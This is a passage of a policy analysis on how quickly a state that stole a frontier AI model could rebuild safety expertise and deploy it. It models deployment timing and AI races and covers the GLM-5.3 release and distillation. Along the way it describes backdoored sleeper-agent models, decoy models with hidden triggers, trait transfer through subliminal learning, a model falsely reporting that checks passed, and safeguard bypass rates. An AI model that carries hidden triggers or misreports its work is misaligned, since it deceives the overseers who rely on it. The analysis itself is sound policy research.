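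More recently, Gilli and Gilli argued in *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018) that conventional weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. Scholars of international relations have often assumed instead that a rising state can catch up cheaply by copying the leader. Gilli and Gilli contrast Imperial Germany, which soon built a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought, with China, which has struggled to produce jet fighters equal to American ones. In War on the Rocks, they quote Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

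Safety work on AI models depends on tacit knowledge. An experienced engineer may notice that a model's reports have become oddly tidy and suspect that a training exercise has rewarded the wrong thing. An experienced auditor learns to tell a real fault from a grader's mistake, and to sense when a model has recognised a test. People can write rules for these judgements, but a beginner who follows them will miss cases the rules don't describe.

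Even so, the comparison with weapons is weak in several ways. A copied jet engine can fail because a factory gets an alloy slightly wrong, but a copy of the weights is exact. The Soviet Union had to wait years for its first test, while a thief can run thousands of tests in a day and learn from each. Developers publish far more about their methods than the US government published about its bombs. A stolen model can also advise a new team on how to test it, because it was trained on much of the public research on AI safety.

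People should therefore gain practical experience faster in this field than in weapons design. The UK institute's record is consistent with that, since it was carrying out advanced attacks less than two years after its launch. But its leaders had already worked at the best laboratories. It's hard to say how long the same progress would take a team that had no experienced staff and relied for expertise on the model it was assessing.

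### Which input is scarce

A state that stole a model may be short of time and experience but not money. One way to test this is to increase one input at a time and see whether the work gets done sooner.

More money alone wouldn't help a large state much, because it already has enough. The highest figure for wide deployment, $175 million, is about a tenth of what Britain plans to give its space agency over the next two years. With ten times as much computing, the state would finish the tests sooner, but the same experts would have more results to interpret. Money would be a limit only for a poor state or one that tried to match the developer in full.

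Spending more would shorten only part of the work. If a state raised the number of officials using the model from 1,000 to 10,000, it could collect six months' worth of tasks in under three weeks, but the project would be harder to keep secret. Repairs have to be made in sequence, because some faults appear only after an earlier repair. If each round takes six weeks and the model needs six rounds, the work takes about eight months, however much the state spends.

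Experience is the hardest resource to obtain. Wide deployment would take 50 to 100 capable people, and the safety teams at the main Chinese AI companies may employ only 40 to 80 in total. Universities and institutes could supply more, but secrecy would keep many of them out. AI labour eases the shortage of readers and test writers more than the shortage of people who can tell when the AI is wrong.

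So the claim is mostly right. Experience is the scarcest input, and a state can save some time by spending more money. But a state could also build experience before a theft by training a team on open-weight models for two years, giving its members security clearance, and having them ready when the weights arrived. The team would still need months with the stolen model, but it would already have done most of its learning.

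## The pressure to deploy before the work is done

A stolen model would lose value while the state studied it, because the state gains only the model's lead over those it could have used anyway. That lead shrinks because developers keep releasing stronger models, and the ones anyone can download follow some months behind.

### How quickly the lead disappears

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. Thirteen models held the record in turn between then and June 2026, so a new one took over about every 53 days. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, above the earlier trend.

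Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months in the period to October 2025. It counted an open model as having caught up once the closed model's score was no longer clearly higher, given the uncertainty in both scores. When it required the open model to score higher outright, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the frontier's rate of 14 points a year.

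These figures may understate the lead. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that the leading companies don't always release their best models. A state that stole an unreleased model would start further ahead than one that stole a model already on sale.

Suppose a state had stolen Claude Fable 5 on the day of its release, 9 June 2026. Five weeks later, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which scored about five points lower on Epoch's index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken Fable 5 by the time Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. By that measure, the state would have had 148 days before anyone could legally download a stronger model.

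The lead seems to last longer in hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in October. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months for models AISI tested in the summer, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

A stolen hacking model also loses value because defenders can use the original to find and fix the flaws that the thief hoped to exploit. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A state that spent half a year testing a stolen copy would find fewer of those flaws still unfixed.

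The thief could slow the decline by training the stolen model further. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, about two months later. *GLM-5.3*, the company's page for the released weights, attributes every gain to post-training. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real software flaws into working attacks, the score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. A state with good engineers might improve a stolen model in the same way. But each round of training would change the model's behaviour, so the safety team would have to repeat much of its testing.

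### What a month of waiting costs

A simple calculation shows how a thief might weigh safety work against the shrinking lead. Suppose the advantage lasts L months and declines evenly, from v a month at the theft to nothing at the end. A thief that spends T months on safety work before deploying the model gets only the remaining benefit:

B(T) = (vL/2)(1 − T/L)²

Let p(T) be the chance of a grave failure after T months of work, and D the loss that such a failure would cause the thief. The thief does best with the T that maximises B(T) − p(T)·D. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

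−p′(T)·D = v(1 − T/L)

The left side is how much a little more safety work would reduce the expected loss, per month of work. The right side is the benefit the thief would give up by waiting.

Suppose L = 8, v = 1 and p = 0.2·e^(−T/2). A thief that deployed immediately would face a 20% chance of grave failure, and two months of work before deployment would cut that to about 7%. A lag of eight months is on the long side of those measured. The values of p are invented, since nobody has measured them for a stolen model.

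| Loss D, in months of benefit at the starting rate | Best delay | Chance of failure after that delay | Net gain | Net gain with no delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 20% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 1.9 months | 7.6% | 0.8 | 0 |
| 30 | 3.2 months | 4.0% | 0.2 | −2.0 |
| 40 | Never deploy | – | 0 | −4.0 |

With these numbers, a thief that deploys at all has no reason to wait longer than four months. If the loss were large enough to justify more delay (D above about 37), deployment would not be worth the risk even after the work was done. Rebuilding enough safety knowledge for wide deployment would probably take one to two years, so a thief that reasoned this way would either deploy with the work unfinished or not deploy widely.

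Slow safety work makes this worse. Suppose cutting the chance of failure to 7% took a year instead of two months. No delay would then be worthwhile, because each month of testing would reduce the risk too little to make up for the benefit lost. The thief should deploy at once if D is below 20 and never deploy if it is above 20.

With D = 20 and a lead of only six months, the total benefit is too small to cover the risk however long the thief works, so it does best not to deploy. In this calculation, the thief hurries mainly because each month of use is worth a lot now, and how fast that value declines matters less. If the thief expected to steal the next version too, the current copy would be less important, and the thief could be more patient.

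D includes only the thief's own loss. Suppose a grave failure would cause a loss of 10 for the thief and 20 for other people. The thief would deploy immediately, while somebody who counted the whole 30 would wait a little over three months. The difference would be largest when the model acts on other countries' computers, because most of the damage would happen there.

The calculation also treats deployment as a single decision and assumes that the state gains nothing from the model while its safety team works. In practice, a state could use the model for some tasks from the first week. It could also stop after an early accident, if the accident was small enough and somebody reported it.

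### When each side fears the other

Rivals affect this calculation only through the length and value of the lead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model the rivalry itself in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams race to build a powerful AI system, and each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, and its system avoids disaster with probability s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity.

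If all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ, the most safety the leader can afford is:

s = Δ/e (and never more than 1)

If the leader took more care than this, the runner-up could overtake it by taking less, and would prefer the risk to letting the leader win. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. With e = 0.5, it chooses 0.4. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman find that more teams and more enmity both increase the danger, and that teams may take greater risks when they know more about each other's capabilities.

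This suggests that a theft could make both the thief and the developer less careful. Stealing the leading developer's model reduces its lead, Δ, so if the developer learned of the theft, it might cut its own testing to regain that lead. If the theft stayed secret, the developer would not have this reason to cut testing, but that advantage would disappear as soon as the developer or its government found out.

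The race in this paper has one finish line, and the winner takes everything. But a stolen model is one of a series, so a state that deploys it two months late loses only two months of benefit. The paper therefore fits best if the state's leaders believe that a decisive ability is close, such as AI that can do most AI research. They might then accept a risk that would look foolish for a model meant to process tax returns.

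*To Regulate or Not*, a later paper by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), also finds that the expected length of the race matters. In its model, developers can follow safety precautions or skip them to go faster. Skipping them risks a setback and, in some versions, a penalty. When a team can reach supremacy quickly, teams that ignore precautions win, and society is worse off. In a longer race, the result depends more on the size of the risk, and under some conditions a regulator that enforced precautions would do more harm than good. Penalties are of little use against a covert programme, because nobody outside it knows what to punish.

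None of these models was designed to describe theft, and all of them assume that each side can judge how risky its own choice is. A thief that lacks the behavioural profile doesn't know p, and may not know how fast testing reduces it. Officials under pressure could easily choose whichever estimate supports the deployment date they already have in mind.

### How developers behave under pressure

GLM-5.3 is the best recent case of a Chinese lab deciding whether to delay a release. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks to finish security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. According to *GLM-5.3*, the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find software flaws, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that the company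 was surprised by how much better it became at exploiting them.

During the delay, selected security partners tried the model in controlled settings. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. They quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights.

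Z.ai then released the weights before the end of August. The company had acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after release, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. In simulated tests a month later, Fasano and colleagues bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers had an interest in the comparison because they work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai that had chosen to restrict its own hacking models. In October, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

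Two weeks was therefore enough to add safeguards but apparently not to make them strong. More time might not have helped much once the weights were open, because Z.ai's screening and monitoring work only on its own service. Most of the harm from misuse would fall on people other than Z.ai. The short delay fits the calculation above for a company with a small D, but one case can't confirm the calculation.

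Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an analysis in a newsletter on AI research, estimates that Z.ai normally takes days to release a finished model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic take months. It suggests that Chinese labs use the saved time to improve their models' scores, and that this may be the main reason they stay near the frontier. If that's right, engineers from such a lab would bring a habit of quick release to a state project, though they would also have seen a company stop for two weeks when a model surprised it.

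American companies hold their models longer before release, but independent testers sometimes get only days of that time. Axios reported in July 2026 that testers often share one connection to the model and soon reach its usage limit, so they can't finish large tests in time.

A thief would have no such limit on access, and could run one kind of test more easily. Chris Canal, head of the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder hacking benchmark would require unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. He would have to bid for them against the Russian and North Korean governments. A state with a large hacking agency probably already has some.

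Companies choose whether to let outsiders test their models, so, as the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan put it, "you have to stay on their good side." Testers in a state project would face similar pressure because they would answer to the officials who wanted the model in service. They couldn't publish their objections, and leaving a secret project would be harder than leaving a company.

Competitive pressure doesn't always lead a developer to release a model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release, but it had customers who could leave and a reputation that another incident would have damaged. A state holding a stolen model might have neither reason to stop.

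### Why a state might hurry

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies market forces, liability law and regulation as the ordinary incentives for a company to make its AI systems safe. All three would be weak for a state using a stolen model in secret. Officials can't easily switch to a competitor, people harmed by the model would struggle to sue over a system whose existence the state denied, and regulators might not know about the model.

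Covert use would also reduce D. If a stolen model made a serious mistake inside a ministry, the state could hide the mistake or blame a person. If the model caused damage abroad, other governments would first have to trace the damage to the state. For a hacking agency, the model might be very valuable in its first weeks, while most of the harm from a failure would fall on foreigners. Such an agency is probably the most likely first user and has the least reason to wait.

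The officials who decide when to deploy may also have interests that differ from the state's. An intelligence chief who obtained the model would want to show results before the next budget or promotion. If the model failed two years later, another official might take the blame. A leader who demanded weekly progress reports could add to the pressure, because safety work often succeeds by preventing failures, which leaves the team with little to report.

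Rivalry adds to the pressure when the state believes the developer's own government is already using a better version. Each month of waiting then seems to put the state about 1.2 points further behind on Epoch's index. Even a false belief can have this effect, and a secret project may have few people who can challenge it.

### Why a state might wait

Unlike an ordinary developer, the thief would worry that somebody might have tampered with its copy. In the early 1980s the CIA learned which Western technologies Soviet agents were trying to obtain, and arranged for them to receive faulty versions. Gus Weiss (1996), a White House official who helped plan the operation, recalls in *The Farewell Dossier* that altered chips ended up in Soviet military equipment and flawed turbines on a gas pipeline. A security service that knows this history would at least ask whether the developer had let it steal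 the model.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) describes language models trained with a hidden trigger. They wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. There is no public evidence that developers put triggers like this in the models they sell, and doing so would endanger their own customers. A decoy model made for thieves would avoid that problem, but the developer would have to make it convincing and get the thieves to take it.

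A state that feared a trigger would not necessarily test the model for longer. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model contains a trigger that no test would find. In the calculation with D = 20, the best delay stays at about two months, because extra work doesn't reduce this part of the risk. But the expected loss rises by 1, which turns a net gain of 0.8 into a net loss of 0.2. The state would then do better not to use the model for anything important, however long it had tested it.

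Rulers who value control have another reason to be careful, because a foreign company trained the stolen model. An agent that ignored instructions or gave officials false information would cause political as well as technical problems. This probably makes D large for any use close to the leadership. A hacking unit that targets other countries has much less reason to hold back on these grounds.

States have also made public commitments to human control. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Such statements, like the passages on loss of control in China's safety framework, give cautious officials something to cite, which may matter inside a bureaucracy. But outsiders can't check whether a secret project follows them.

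The state would probably rush to deploy the model in covert operations but take more care with the leadership's own systems and nuclear forces. Ordinary ministries are harder to predict. Failures there would hurt the state itself, but slowly and in many places, so each office might see too little of the damage to ask for a delay.

### Ways to do less of the work

A state can limit what it does with the stolen model so that it needs less safety knowledge, rather than finishing the safety work or ignoring it.

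The state could start with a narrow use, such as translating documents or checking code for flaws. If a job has 20 kinds of task, and the model makes no serious mistake in 1,000 trials of each, the state can be 95% confident that the failure rate on any one kind is below about 0.3%. That takes 20,000 trials, or $40,000 at $2 each. A general assistant might face 1,000 kinds of task, which would take a million trials, and someone would have to devise them all. The narrow tests wouldn't show how the model behaves on other work, and officials who like a tool soon use it for other work. The tests also wouldn't rule out faults rarer than 0.3%. At 10,000 tasks a day, those could still cause up to 30 failures daily.

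Learning enough for a closed setting would probably take three to six months, which is most of the lead, but the officials could use the model during that time. They would learn little about how it responded to hostile messages or the public, so the results wouldn't justify deploying it widely later. A closed setting also carries risks. Axios reported that Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wrote on X after the Hugging Face break-in that a capable misaligned model could already cause harm in training or internal tests.

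With staged access, the state would give the model to a few users first and add more as results came in. Z.ai did this briefly with GLM-5.3. In the calculation, the state loses 1.75 of its total benefit of 4 if it delays by two months. If a tenth of the intended users had the model during those two months, the state would recover about a tenth of that loss and learn from their work. The state would have to decide in advance what would stop the expansion, because after each stage more officials would depend on the model and object to losing it.

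Staged access can miss faults that appear only at scale. Fifty officials running one agent each would not have revealed that 1,200 agents might find a way to communicate and attack an outside company together. The first users are also likely to be unusually capable and careful, and foreign attackers may ignore the system until it handles something they want.

The most ambitious way to reduce the work is to keep the stolen model in a laboratory and train a domestic model on its answers. This is distillation, but the state would have advantages over an ordinary customer. It could ask as many questions as its computers allowed and read all of the model's written reasoning. Its engineers would already know the domestic model and have its training logs, so they could trace a new fault to its cause. The state could also deploy the domestic model without exposing the stolen weights, and if somebody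 noticed a resemblance, it could admit to ordinary distillation, which US agencies already allege.

A hidden trigger would probably not carry over unless the training questions happened to set it off, but other traits might. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a model with a trait, such as a fondness for owls, generate lists of numbers, and then trained a second model on them. The second model acquired the trait, although nothing in the numbers referred to it. This happened when both models came from the same base model and generally failed when they didn't, so a domestic model with a different base should be fairly safe from this route. It could still learn the stolen model's faults from answers that plainly contain them. If the accounting model falsely reports that checks passed, and those reports end up in the training data, the domestic model will learn to do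 the same.

The state wouldn't know which of the stolen model's faults or fixes the domestic model had picked up, so it would have to profile the domestic model's behaviour from scratch. The domestic model might also fall short of the stolen model's ability. Interconnects argues that distillation is not the main reason for Z.ai's success, because a lab can't copy training environments, or the systems for running them at scale, from a model's answers. If the training took about two months, as the step from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 did, the frontier would have moved about two more points ahead of the stolen model.
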